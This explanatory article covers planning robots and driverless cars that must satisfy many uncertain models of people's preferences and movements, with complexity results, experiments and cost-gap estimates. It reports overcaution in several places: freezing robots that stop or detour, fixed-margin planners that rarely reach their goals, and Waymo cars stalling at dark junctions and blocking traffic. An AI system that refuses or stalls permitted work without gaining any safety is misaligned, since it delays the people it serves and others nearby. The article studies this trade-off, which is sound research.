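Checking a finished plan is still quick, because the planner can simulate it in each model in turn. To find a plan, the planner can combine the models into one larger classical problem. It makes a copy of every fact for each model, so a task with 20 facts and three models becomes one with 60 facts. Each action changes every copy according to that copy's model, and the goal must hold in all of them. For a short list of models, full-coverage planning is therefore the same type of problem as ordinary planning, though the combined problem can take far longer to solve.

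### Too many models to list

Thirty uncertain details, each either true or false, give more than a billion possible models, so copying every fact for every model is impractical. Planners can sample the models instead, but a plan that works in every sampled model may still fail in others. Conformant planning means finding one sequence of actions that is certain to work in every case, without any observations.

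Computer scientists compare the difficulty of such problems by the time or memory they require in the worst case. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that classical planning is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

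A task with n facts has up to 2^n states, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. Writing down such a plan could take too much memory, but the computer only needs to work out whether one exists. It tries each state as a possible halfway point and checks both halves the same way. After about n halvings, each piece is a single action, so the computer never has to store more than about n states at once. Classical planning is therefore in PSPACE. Bylander showed that it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE by turning each step that a computer with limited memory can take into a planning action.

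The result holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) build on it in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*. Planning becomes easier if actions can make facts true but never false, because a plan then needs at most one step per fact. The problem is then NP-complete, which researchers generally believe is easier than PSPACE-complete.

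Finding the cheapest plan can be harder than finding any plan. When each action requires one fact to be true and makes one fact true, a computer can quickly determine whether a plan exists, but Bylander showed that determining whether a plan exists within a given number of steps is NP-complete. Measuring a cost gap means solving this harder problem.

Haslum and Jonsson (1999), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, proved that conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. The planner has to track a set of possible states, called a belief state. With n facts there are 2^n states, and therefore 2^(2^n) sets of states. Ten facts give 1,024 states, but the number of possible sets has 309 digits.

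A shortest plan never returns to the same set of possible states, so it has at most 2^(2^n) steps. The computer can explore such plans by storing only the current set and a step counter, each taking about 2^n bits. To prove that the problem is no easier than this, Haslum and Jonsson started from a known EXPSPACE-complete problem, determining whether a text pattern matches every possible string. They turned each character into an action, so every plan spells out a string. A plan succeeds only if its string is certain not to match the pattern.

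That proof uses actions with unpredictable effects, which the incomplete models above do not have. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, proved that the problem is just as hard when every action is predictable and only the starting state is unknown. In this proof, the plan must write out a long computation step by step. One memory cell is checked, but the planner has no information about which one, so a plan that is certain to succeed must get every cell right. The checked cell stays the same throughout the plan, as do the hidden facts about the gripper.

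Conformant planning is provably harder than classical planning in the worst case, because the space hierarchy theorem shows that some problems in EXPSPACE cannot be solved with polynomial memory. But many standard test problems have a simpler structure that planners can exploit. Haslum and Jonsson also show that if a plan's length can grow only polynomially with the size of the task, the problem is in PSPACE, like classical planning. A hospital would accept such a limit, since it can't use a delivery plan with more steps than the robot could ever take.

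Observations can lower execution cost, but they make planning even harder. A planner that uses signs like the one at the ward door must plan what the robot will do next for each thing it might read. Rintanen proved that finding a branching plan guaranteed to succeed with partial observations is complete for 2-EXP, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time.

### Choosing which models to drop

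When the models differ in their dynamics and somebody has already chosen which ones the planner may ignore, a plan that covers only the rest is usually easier to find than one that covers them all, because the planner has fewer states to track. If only one model remains, the planner solves an ordinary planning problem.

The planner has more work to do when it must choose which models to satisfy. A set of k models has 2^k subsets, which is more than a million for 20 models. Some subsets may be easy to reject, but in the worst case the planner has to consider a large share of them.

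This can reverse the usual order of difficulty. When models only forbid states, a full-coverage planner removes those states and has at most |S| left. A planner that may break some rules has to remember which ones it has already broken, because breaking the same person's rule again doesn't reduce coverage any further. It therefore has up to

|S| × 2^k

combinations to search. For a building with 1,000 states and ten people's rules, that is about a million, compared with at most 1,000 for full coverage. With three people there are only 8,000, so the difference matters less.

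Finding a plan that disturbs as few people as possible is hard even in a simple building. A robot has to pass through a series of rooms, each with several doors. Every door belongs to someone who doesn't want robots to use it, so no plan satisfies everyone. One person may own doors to many rooms. To disturb the fewest people, the robot has to find the smallest group that includes the owner of at least one door to each room. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard.

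Measuring a finished plan's coverage can also be harder than checking whether the plan has full coverage. Nguyen proved that computing a plan's coverage, or robustness, is #P-complete, which makes it a counting problem at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. One completion in which the plan fails is enough to show that it lacks full coverage. In Nguyen's proof, a plan's coverage equals the share of true/false assignments that satisfy a list of conditions of the form "x or y". Making every variable false breaks all the conditions, so the plan lacks full coverage, but calculating its exact coverage still requires counting all the assignments that work.

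The contrast is greatest when actions have random effects and the robot cannot observe anything. Rintanen cites a proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with a probability of at least, say, 0.9. An algorithm does exist if success has to be certain, because it only needs to track which states are possible, and there are finitely many sets of states. With a threshold of 0.9, it has to track exact probabilities, which can take infinitely many values. Longer plans might also keep raising the probability of success, so the planner cannot determine when to stop searching. The container and satellite tasks avoid this problem because each has a fixed number of completions, and every action is predictable within each completion.

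### One policy for several environments

A planner can efficiently compute the best policy for a single, known MDP. It is harder to find one policy that performs well in several possible MDPs, or environments, when the robot cannot observe which one is real. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) represents this problem as a table with a row for each policy, a column for each environment, and a tick wherever the policy performs well enough. A full-coverage policy has a tick in every column, but there are usually far too many rows to check one by one. The paper cites proofs that several versions of this problem are NP-hard or coNP-hard. Lutz and colleagues (2026) report a similar hardness result for worst-case regret.

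In the paper's example, a beetle starts in one of three corners of a small grid and has to reach the fourth. It must always move in the same direction on tiles of the same colour, and a fountain in the middle sprays it in a random direction. The solver chooses a direction for one colour at a time. After each choice, it calculates the best result that could still be possible. If even that is too low, the solver discards every policy that includes the choices made so far. In experiments on a few hundred test problems, the solver was competitive with specialised methods and orders of magnitude faster than solving the whole problem as a single optimization program.

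The beetle's policy has no memory, which is no disadvantage in a single MDP but can reduce coverage when there are several. Suppose a robot in a lobby can try the lift or a side door, but its badge works on only one of them. A policy that always chooses the same action in the lobby works in only one of the two environments. A robot that remembers a failed attempt can try the other way and succeed in both. Designers can add this memory to the state, but the planner then has more states to search.

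If a policy must perform well in every environment, a planner can reject it after finding one environment where it performs badly. A planner searching for the policy that performs well in the most environments cannot reject it so soon, because it may still perform well in all the others.

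## Robots and driverless cars that allow for everything people might do

A robot that crosses a busy room has to predict where people will walk. Here each stakeholder model describes one way a person might move, and the constraint in every model is that the robot must not hit that person. The robot in the lobby had to try a door to find out whether its badge worked, but a robot among people can often learn which prediction is right by watching for a second or two. The cost of covering every prediction therefore depends heavily on whether the robot's plan uses what it will soon learn.

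### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, which can arise when a robot tries to avoid every path that the people around it might take. Once the crowd is complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, another case in which no plan satisfies every model. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary detours, although a usable path typically exists.

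One cause is that predictions become vaguer further into the future. Suppose a person is standing in the middle of a corridor 2 metres wide and can move at up to 1 metre per second in any direction. Within one second she could reach either wall, so a robot that must avoid every place she could be cannot plan a way past her. Stopping doesn't satisfy every model either, because she might walk into the robot.

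*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that even perfect predictions of each person's path would not always get a robot through a crowd, because a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder leaves no gap. In one run in a university cafeteria, the robot swung so far out of people's way that it hit a wall, while the people were passing between one another.

The predictions did not account for people making room for each other. Trautman's planner predicts everyone's path jointly, including the robot's own, so the predicted paths bend around one another and leave gaps. He compared several planners over 488 runs in the cafeteria. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version of his planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted each person's path separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often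 as that version, so its caution did not make it safer.

However, counting on cooperation reduces coverage, because the planner gives little weight to models in which nobody steps aside. Someone looking at a phone, for example, may not make room.

Robots can also lose a lot of time without stopping completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one experiment in which performance fell by a factor of three at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not freeze until the density reached 0.55. The paper therefore treats milder over-caution, such as a driverless car creeping across a junction, as part of the same problem as freezing.

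### Three ways to plan a left turn

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, simulate a driverless car that is turning left at a junction without traffic lights. A human driver is approaching in the opposite lane and may either go straight or turn left. There are three ways to plan the turn:

1. The car follows a single path that avoids both of the other driver's possible paths throughout.
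2. The car makes a contingency plan. It avoids both possible paths until a set moment, the branching time, and then follows one of two branches. Each branch avoids only one of the possible paths.
3. The car plans for the likeliest prediction and ignores the other. This amounts to a contingency plan with a branching time of zero.

As with wait-and-see decisions, the best contingency plan never has a higher planned cost than the best single path. Branching earlier can lower the planned cost further, because the car spends less time avoiding both of the paths the other driver might take. But the plan is only safe if the car has identified the other driver's goal by the time it branches.

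The car learns by Bayes' rule. After each observation, it updates the probability b(g) of each goal g:

new b(g) ∝ P(u | x, g) × b(g)

where u is what the other driver just did and x is where she was. As an illustration, suppose she is turning left, and each thing she does is 1.5 times as likely for a driver turning left as for one going straight. If the car starts with even odds, it needs six observations to be 90% sure. The simulated car makes an observation about every 0.09 seconds, so this takes about half a second. If it starts out 90% sure of the wrong goal, it needs eleven observations, or about a second.

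In one version of the experiment, the car branches after 0.33 seconds, which gives it time for three observations. If it started from even odds, it assigns only a 77% probability to her turning left, and if it started from the wrong belief, it still rates the wrong goal as more likely. It has to choose a branch anyway, and by then it may be so far into the junction that no path avoids both possibilities.

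Bajcsy and colleagues avoid this by calculating the longest time the car could need to work out the other driver's goal. They model her as trying to hide it, but allow her only moves that are reasonably likely for a driver with that goal. They find how long the car would need to become 90% sure of each goal, then have the plan branch at the later of the two times.

| Plan | Car's starting belief | Distance left to its goal (m) | Smallest gap between the cars (m) |
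|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid both throughout | – | 6.88 | 0.73 |
| Branch after 0.33 seconds | correct | 5.13 | 0.19 |
| Branch after 0.33 seconds | even odds | 6.10 | −0.76 |
| Branch after 0.33 seconds | wrong | 5.13 | −1.55 |
| Branch at the worst-case time | correct | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| Branch at the worst-case time | even odds | 3.42 | 0.55 |
| Branch at the worst-case time | wrong | 5.25 | 0.54 |

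The figures are averages over different starting speeds and goals, and a negative gap means a collision. With even odds, the car that branched at the worst-case time got about 3.5 metres closer to its goal than the car that avoided both possibilities throughout. Both plans protect the other driver whichever way she goes, apart from the small doubt that remains at 90% confidence. Most of the difference therefore comes from committing to one path, not from protecting her.

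When the car started with even odds, branching early led to collisions and to less progress than branching late. A low planned cost is little use if the plan relies on information the car doesn't have yet. The other plans may not have been safe in every run either, since the gaps between the cars varied by more than their average size.

The right branching time also depends on the surroundings. In a simulated bookshop, Bajcsy and colleagues calculated how soon a robot could detect that a person was not heading for the door as expected. In the best case, this took 0.9 seconds in some places and 2.72 seconds in others. Detection is quicker in open space, where the person can walk directly away from the door, than in a cramped corner, where she might make the same few moves whether or not she was heading for it.

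### Planners that learn how cautious to be

Earlier experiments had shown that a fixed level of caution can waste time. For *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) recorded 16 people walking across a room and simulated a small drone flying past them. One version of the drone used a fixed high confidence in its predictions, one used a fixed low confidence, and one adjusted its confidence according to how well the predictions matched the person's movements. All three accepted plans with an estimated collision probability of up to 1%, so none aimed to allow for everything a person might do.

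When people walked straight to the expected goal, the three versions performed about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model, the version that adjusted its trust generally kept a greater distance and arrived sooner than either of the others. When people headed for a goal that the drone had no record of, it was also several seconds faster and kept a similar distance. The always-cautious drone's caution therefore slowed it down without making it safer.

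*Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) measures the trade-off on a simulated four-lane motorway. A car had to move from the rightmost lane to the leftmost within a kilometre, among drivers who ranged from timid to aggressive. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the lane in time and lost λ whenever any vehicle braked hard or drove too slowly, so a higher λ made the planner more cautious.

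The researchers ran 5,000 simulations at each of five values of λ. For each planner, they drew a safety-efficiency front, a curve showing how often the car reached its lane at each level of safety. This let them compare planners without first deciding how much a delay matters relative to a near miss.

A planner that assumed every driver was average often reached the lane but caused many unsafe events. Another treated each driver's traits as changing at random from moment to moment, so it could never learn who was aggressive. It could be very safe, but it reached the lane in at most 80% of runs. The best planner that learned about individual drivers typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50% compared with these two. It came closest to a planner with perfect information when drivers' traits were correlated, for example when fast drivers also left small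 gaps, because the car could then infer one trait from another.

More caution did not always make the car safer. On two of the curves, raising λ at one point increased the share of runs with an unsafe event. Sunberg and Kochenderfer suggest that the more cautious car stayed on the road longer, which left more time for an unsafe event to happen, even though there was less hard braking per kilometre. Their simulation ruled out crashes by design, so the curves show only how often drivers had to brake hard or slow down too much.

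### The time cost of avoiding every collision

In *HumanHalo*, Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues (2025) give more direct figures for the time that safety takes. They simulated a small drone flying to a goal while real people's recorded movements played back around it. A run counted as collision-free if the drone stayed at least half a metre from every part of a person's body.

One of the methods they tested, CBF-QP, uses a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the drone is beyond the minimum distance and falls to zero at that distance. The closer the drone gets to that distance, the more slowly it may approach. At each moment, the method makes the smallest change to the drone's intended movement that satisfies this rule.

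HumanHalo instead calculates everywhere the person and the drone could each be over the next second. The two regions may overlap, but the drone's region must never lie entirely inside the person's, because the drone would then have no escape. This rule restricts only the drone's next movement, and the drone plans again 40 times a second. The method is similar to a contingency plan with a very early branching time, but the drone checks at each step that it still has a way out.

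| Method | Time, one person (s) | Collision-free, one person | Collision-free, two people, poor forecast | Collision-free, corridor | Reached goal safely, corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 3.96 | 94% | 91% | 14% | 14% |
| Avoid the predicted path only | 4.09 | 94% | 89% | – | – |
| CBF-QP | 4.43 | 100% | 98% | 94% | 50% |
| HumanHalo | 4.17 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |

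The one-person columns are for accurate forecasts. CBF-QP took 0.47 seconds (12%) longer than the drone with no safety constraint, and HumanHalo took 0.21 seconds (5%) longer. HumanHalo avoided every collision, so more than half of CBF-QP's extra time came from its method and wasn't needed to avoid collisions. Avoiding only the predicted path added 0.13 seconds and prevented no additional collisions.

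These differences may understate the extra time HumanHalo takes, because the times appear to cover only runs in which the drone reached its goal within the time limit. With HumanHalo, the drone missed that limit in 2% of the one-person runs.

The constraint hindered the drone much more in the corridor, which was 2 metres wide with a ceiling too low for the drone to fly over the person. HumanHalo stayed clear of the person every time but failed to finish in 18% of runs. The constraint was still well worth having, because without it the drone reached its goal safely in only 14% of runs.

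The drone's speed depended more on how far ahead it planned than on the safety rule. With one person, extending HumanHalo's planning from 1 second ahead to 1.5 seconds cut the flight time from 4.17 to 3.52 seconds and roughly doubled the computing time. That made it faster than the unconstrained drone in the table. But the unconstrained drone planned only 1 second ahead and might also have been faster if it had planned further, so the comparison doesn't show that the safety rule saved time.

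HumanHalo's "everything a person might do" also has limits, because it assumes that no part of the body moves faster than 1 metre per second or accelerates at more than 1 metre per second squared. These bounds covered all the movements in the recordings, but a person who starts running would exceed them. Raising the bounds would cover more people but slow the drone down. The safety guarantee also assumes that the drone will still have a permitted movement at the next step. HumanHalo does not prove this, but it held in all normal runs. The recorded people could not react to the drone, so the tests did not include the cooperation that Trautman relied on or anyone deliberately getting in the way.

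### Choosing a safety margin by conformal risk control

A robot that uses a control barrier function can still hit a person who moves differently than predicted. Designers can add a safety margin, but one large enough to cover the worst prediction error may stop the robot from making progress. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the margin based on past prediction errors.

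Their robot calculates a safety score from its own movement and the person's predicted movement. It may act only if the score is at least λ, which here stands for the safety margin. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that keeps the average of a chosen loss below a set limit without assuming that errors follow a particular distribution. The loss here is the amount by which the error in the score exceeds the margin:

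loss = max(0, error − λ)

The method chooses the smallest λ for which

(sum of past losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of past errors, B is the largest loss possible, and α is the limit on the average loss. Adding B allows for the next error being as bad as possible.

Suppose two of nine past errors are 1.4 and 1.0, and the rest are below 0.5. If B is 2 and α is 0.3, the losses may add up to at most 1. A margin of 0.7 gives losses of 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to exactly 1. Covering every past error would require a margin of 1.4, twice as large.

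The basic method assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, but a person's movements depend on what has just happened. Gonzales and colleagues therefore give later observations more weight. They calculate suitable margins for many simulated encounters and train a small neural network to choose a margin based on the current situation. The robot then keeps a larger margin when the person is harder to predict.

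They compared this with a margin fixed in advance and with no margin. In one test, a person walked towards the robot and passed on a random side. In the other, the robot crossed a crowd simulated from data on real pedestrians.

| Margin | Head-on: collisions | Head-on: reached goal | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
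| Adjusted | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

In the head-on test, the fixed margin eliminated the last 2% of collisions but reduced the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal within the time limit from 78% to 14%. In the crowd, the fixed margin was worse on both measures. The researchers don't report travel times, so these results show how often caution prevented the robot from arriving in time but not how many seconds it added.

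The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. The target was 99% safety at each time step, and the head-on test had 80 steps. If the risk were 1% at every step and the steps were independent, the robot would have a 55% chance of breaking the safety rule at least once. The researchers also acknowledge that the robot didn't quite meet the target, because the network's margins are only estimates. They add that the method would perform worse if people behaved differently from those in the data.

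### Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights at major junctions in San Francisco, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had to suspend its service. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that cars stopped in the middle of rides. Fortune (2025) described videos of some stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

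Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but can also request a "confirmation check", according to a company statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive. During the power cut, the company received more requests than it could handle, so some cars were waiting for an answer even though they had a plan available. The cause was therefore different from the freezing robot problem, in which the planner finds no safe path.

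Earlier examples treated the cost of a query, such as a confirmation check, as fixed. That is reasonable for one household robot, but not for a fleet whose cars all meet the same problem at once. If 200 cars send a request at the same moment and ten people each answer one a minute, the last car waits 20 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of cars frozen.

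Much of the delay fell on passengers and other road users. A stopped car is unlikely to hit anyone, but it can block people who need to get past. Counting only the car's own delay would therefore underestimate the delay its caution causes. The full amount is hard to establish because dark traffic lights slow everyone down. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of lights affected.

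During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to their depots in waves. It then announced a software update that would let the cars cross junctions with dark traffic lights "more decisively", and changes to its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. The update should keep traffic moving, but it leaves more decisions to the car.

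Stalled cars caused trouble again in 2026, for other reasons. During San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, Waymo cars idling in heavy traffic ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie then called for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (*San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, Campbell, 2026).

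Neither incident tested the update for dark traffic lights, but both show the limits of fixing one situation at a time. Waymo's cars, by then in 15 US cities, kept encountering situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

Despite these delays, Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers do, according to company data cited in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026). The article also summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

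Driverless cars have problems besides stopping too readily. In the same week as the floods, California's regulator ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

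## How to estimate the cost gap

Schaefer and colleagues flew the same simulated drone with and without a safety constraint to measure how much time the constraint added. A designer who has to choose a plan in advance needs to estimate that difference. Some methods need only two runs of a planner, while others need a large sample of stakeholder models.

All the methods below estimate a difference in execution cost, which excludes planning time and the time people spend answering questions. The harm from a broken rule counts only if the designer assigns it a cost.

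### Solving for both plans

The most direct method is to find the cheapest full-coverage plan and the cheapest plan at the lower coverage, then subtract the second plan's cost from the first's. If both plans are optimal, the difference is exact for the models in the set. Saisubramanian and colleagues calculated slack this way and found a gap of 11 minutes for the household robot.

Estimating the gap takes only one extra planner run if the cheaper plan can ignore every constraint, but it can take many if that plan must satisfy some of them. Suppose ten people each have a rule, and the designer wants the cheapest plan that respects at least nine of the rules. The planner can solve ten problems, each leaving out a different person's rule. If the plan must respect at least 15 of 20 rules, there are 15,504 problems to solve. A single search that records which rules the robot has broken can replace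 these runs, but in the worst case its size doubles with each additional person.

### Upper and lower bounds

In large problems, the planner may not be able to find either optimal plan, but it can still bound the gap. The cost of any full-coverage plan it finds is an upper bound on the cost of the best one. For a lower bound, it drops some of the constraints and solves the easier problem exactly, since adding the constraints back cannot lower the minimum cost.

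Suppose the planner finds a 12-minute plan that satisfies every stakeholder model, and the best plan with half the rules removed takes 9 minutes. When the plan needs to satisfy only some of the models, the planner finds a 6-minute plan and a lower bound of 5 minutes.

| | At least (minutes) | At most (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest full-coverage plan | 9 | 12 |
| Cheapest partial-coverage plan | 5 | 6 |
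| Cost gap | 9 − 6 = 3 | 12 − 5 = 7 |

Subtracting the partial-coverage plan's time from the full-coverage plan's gives 12 − 6 = 6 minutes, but the true gap could be from 3 to 7 minutes. If the planner later finds a 10-minute full-coverage plan, the gap is at most 5 minutes. A negative lower limit can be replaced by zero, because full coverage never takes less time than partial coverage.

The lower bound can be far too low when each route is a fallback for another. In the hospital with three closures, the actual cost is 10 minutes, but dropping the quiet-room rule gives a lower bound of 6, and dropping either of the other two gives an even lower bound.

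If the planner finds no full-coverage plan, one may still exist, but the planner has no upper bound on its cost. If the easier problem has no solution, full coverage is impossible.

### Shadow prices

A shadow price is the rate at which the minimum cost falls as the designer loosens a constraint slightly. It comes from the dual of the linear program, a second program that assigns a shadow price to each constraint. Most solvers solve both programs together, so finding the shadow prices takes almost no extra computation.

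The household robot's program has a separate constraint for each forbidden state, and the individual prices are of little use. Once the carpet is dirty it stays dirty, so permission to enter one of those states doesn't help while the later ones are still forbidden. The designer needs one limit for the whole feature, such as the share of trips on which the robot may dirty the carpet. With a limit of 1%, the robot takes the 4-minute carpet route on one trip in a hundred and the 15-minute detour on the rest. This saves 0.11 minutes per trip on average, so the shadow price is 11 minutes. (At a limit of exactly zero the price isn't unique, and a solver may report a higher one, so a small positive limit works better.)

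Shadow prices are accurate only for small relaxations of a constraint. When three people have each closed one of the hospital's indoor routes, the shadow prices are 6 minutes for the corridor, 5 for the lift and 4 for the quiet room. If each person lets the robot through on 1% of trips, the average saving is 0.15 minutes, which is exactly 1% of the sum of the shadow prices. If each lets it through on every trip, the same calculation gives a saving of 15 minutes on a 10-minute journey. The real saving is 6 minutes, because the robot can take only one route per trip.

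The shadow price multiplied by the size of the relaxation is an upper bound on the cost gap, because as a designer keeps loosening a linear program's constraints in the same proportions, each further step of equal size saves no more than the one before. The bound may not be meaningful, though, because a family that wants no robots in the quiet room hasn't agreed to let one trip in a hundred go through it.

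### The whole frontier

A designer can trace the whole frontier, which gives the lowest cost at every level of coverage, instead of measuring the gap from a single point. One way is to add a penalty for broken rules to the cost and solve the problem again with different penalties. Sunberg and Kochenderfer, who drew such curves for their simulated motorway, point out that this method finds only points on the frontier's convex hull, so it misses plans where the frontier curves inward.

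For example, suppose the hospital's lift route took 5.5 minutes instead of 5. When the planner has three guesses about one manager's rule, the lift would still be the fastest route with a coverage of at least 0.7. But no penalty would select it, because any penalty high enough to make the lift better than the corridor would make the quiet room better still. Setting a limit on cost or coverage avoids this problem.

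Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, use a limit. An explicable robot behaves as people expect, but their expectations may come from a mistaken model of what it can do. The robot in this method has two MDPs, its own and the person's. It looks for the policy with the highest return in the person's model, subject to

return in the robot's model ≥ δ × the best possible return in that model

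from every state. The designer chooses δ, which is at most 1. At 0.9, the robot may give up a tenth of its own return to meet the person's expectations. Hanni and colleagues call this a safety bound because they assume that unsafe behaviour has a low return in the robot's model.

One policy may be better than another from one starting state and worse from a different one, so there can be several best policies. These form a Pareto set, meaning that no other policy is at least as good as one of them from every state and better from some. Each value of δ has its own Pareto set, and repeating the search with different values shows the trade-off between the two models.

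The exact search starts with the robot's own best policy and changes one action at a time, never raising the robot's return. It abandons a branch once that return falls below the bound in any state. This search provably finds the whole Pareto set. A faster, greedy search keeps making changes that raise the return in the person's model while respecting the bound, and it outputs one policy from the set.

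Both searches were tested in two settings. One is a small grid beside a cliff, where the person wrongly believes the robot might slip. The other is a cave where the robot collects coins while avoiding a monster called the wumpus. The table shows results for the exact search.

| δ | Cliff: policies checked | Cliff: time (min) | Cliff: size of Pareto set | Cave: policies checked | Cave: time (min) | Cave: size of Pareto set |
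|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 256 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 2,816 | 1.7 | 1 | 13 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.93 | 7,424 | 4.3 | 1 | 179 | 4.1 | 25 |
| 0.90 | about 149,000 | 90.3 | 3 | 729 | 42.1 | 197 |

Allowing the robot to give up more of its return made the exact search much slower, and in the cave it left the designer with 197 policies to choose from. The greedy search took about a second near the cliff and 12 seconds in the cave at δ = 0.90. The cave was manageable only after the researchers sorted its 2,116 states into 15 groups and required the same action throughout each group. The guarantees then hold only if the same action is appropriate for every state in a group.

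In the cliff example, the robot's best route along the edge has a return of 94, and the longest detour, which stays as far from the edge as possible, has a return of 90. Ignoring discounting, the cost gap is 4 units, or about 4%. Hanni and colleagues suggest using such a calculation to choose δ, which here would be 90/94, or about 0.957.

In a test with a real robot, a person expected it to put a napkin beside her plate, but a vase was in the way. The robot's own best plan was to leave the napkin by the vase, farther from her. With δ at 0.85, it drove around to her side and put the napkin by the plate. At 0.80, which gave it a larger allowance, it moved the vase out of the way first and then put the napkin in the same place.

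The method covers one person whose model the robot already has. To extend it to a set of models, a designer could keep the limit on the robot's return and maximise coverage instead. This would give a true frontier of cost against coverage, but the planner would also have to check each policy against every model.

### A budget for deviations

Sometimes the models differ in many small quantities, such as how long each person takes to open a door. A full-coverage plan then has to allow for every quantity being at its worst at once. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim's 2004 paper *The Price of Robustness* lets the designer set a limit, Γ, on how many quantities may deviate, and the plan must work whichever ones do. Γ can range from zero, which allows for no deviations, to the total number of quantities, which allows for all of them to deviate.

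Suppose a robot visits 16 wards, and each stop may take up to a minute more or less than expected. A plan that allows for a delay at every stop needs 16 spare minutes. A plan with a budget of 8 allows for full delays at only eight stops, so it needs 8 spare minutes, and the robot is certain to finish on time if no more than eight stops run late.

It may still finish on time if more do, because other stops may be quicker than expected. If the n deviations are independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability that the plan breaks its limit is at most

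exp(−Γ² / 2n)

For the 16 wards, this bound is exp(−64/32), or 13.5%. A tighter bound in the same paper is about 3.8%, so half the spare time is enough for at least 96% reliability.

Bertsimas and Sim's main example is a knapsack problem, in which a planner chooses the most valuable selection from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit. Each item's weight may differ from its expected value by up to 10%. With no protection, the best selection is worth 5,592. With Γ, the number of weights allowed to deviate, set to 36.8 (the fraction lets one weight deviate partway), it is worth 5,506, a loss of 1.54%, and the probability of exceeding the limit is at most about 0.57%. Full protection reduces the value to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. Removing the remaining risk therefore lowers the value by another 223, more than twice the 86 lost to reach Γ = 36.8.

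These probabilities depend on the deviations being independent, but a fire alarm in the hospital could delay every ward at once. Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, show how much this matters in a system that plans trips within a budget. In their model, flight, hotel and attraction prices rise and fall together. When they treated the prices as independent, 92% of the plans they released had more than the permitted 10% chance of going over budget. When they allowed for a rise in each price separately, every plan stayed within that limit, but they produced a plan for only 30% of requests. They produced plans for 60% of requests when they calculated the risk for the total price, including the links between prices.

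### Minimax regret

Planning for the worst case can also lead to a poor choice when every plan does badly under one model. Suppose the main hall takes 5 minutes on a quiet day and 21 on a busy one, while a side passage takes 18 and 20. A planner that minimises the worst-case time chooses the side passage, which saves one minute on busy days but loses 13 on quiet ones. A planner that uses minimax regret minimises the most time a plan could lose compared with the best plan for the same day. This maximum regret is 13 minutes for the side passage and 1 for the main hall, so it chooses the main hall.

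Regret is a cost gap because it compares a plan's cost with that of a plan made for the true model alone. When the hospital planner has three guesses about one manager's rule, the outdoor route has a regret of 5 minutes if the corridor is off limits and 6 minutes if the lift or the quiet room is. The average regret, weighted by the probabilities of the guesses, is 5.4 minutes, so knowing the rule would save the robot that much time per trip on average.

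*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) calculates regret one action at a time. Each action's regret is the amount it adds to the expected cost if the robot acts optimally afterwards. A policy's total regret is the sum of these amounts over all the actions it is expected to take. The planner can therefore minimise the worst-case regret by working through the states repeatedly, much as it would for an ordinary MDP.

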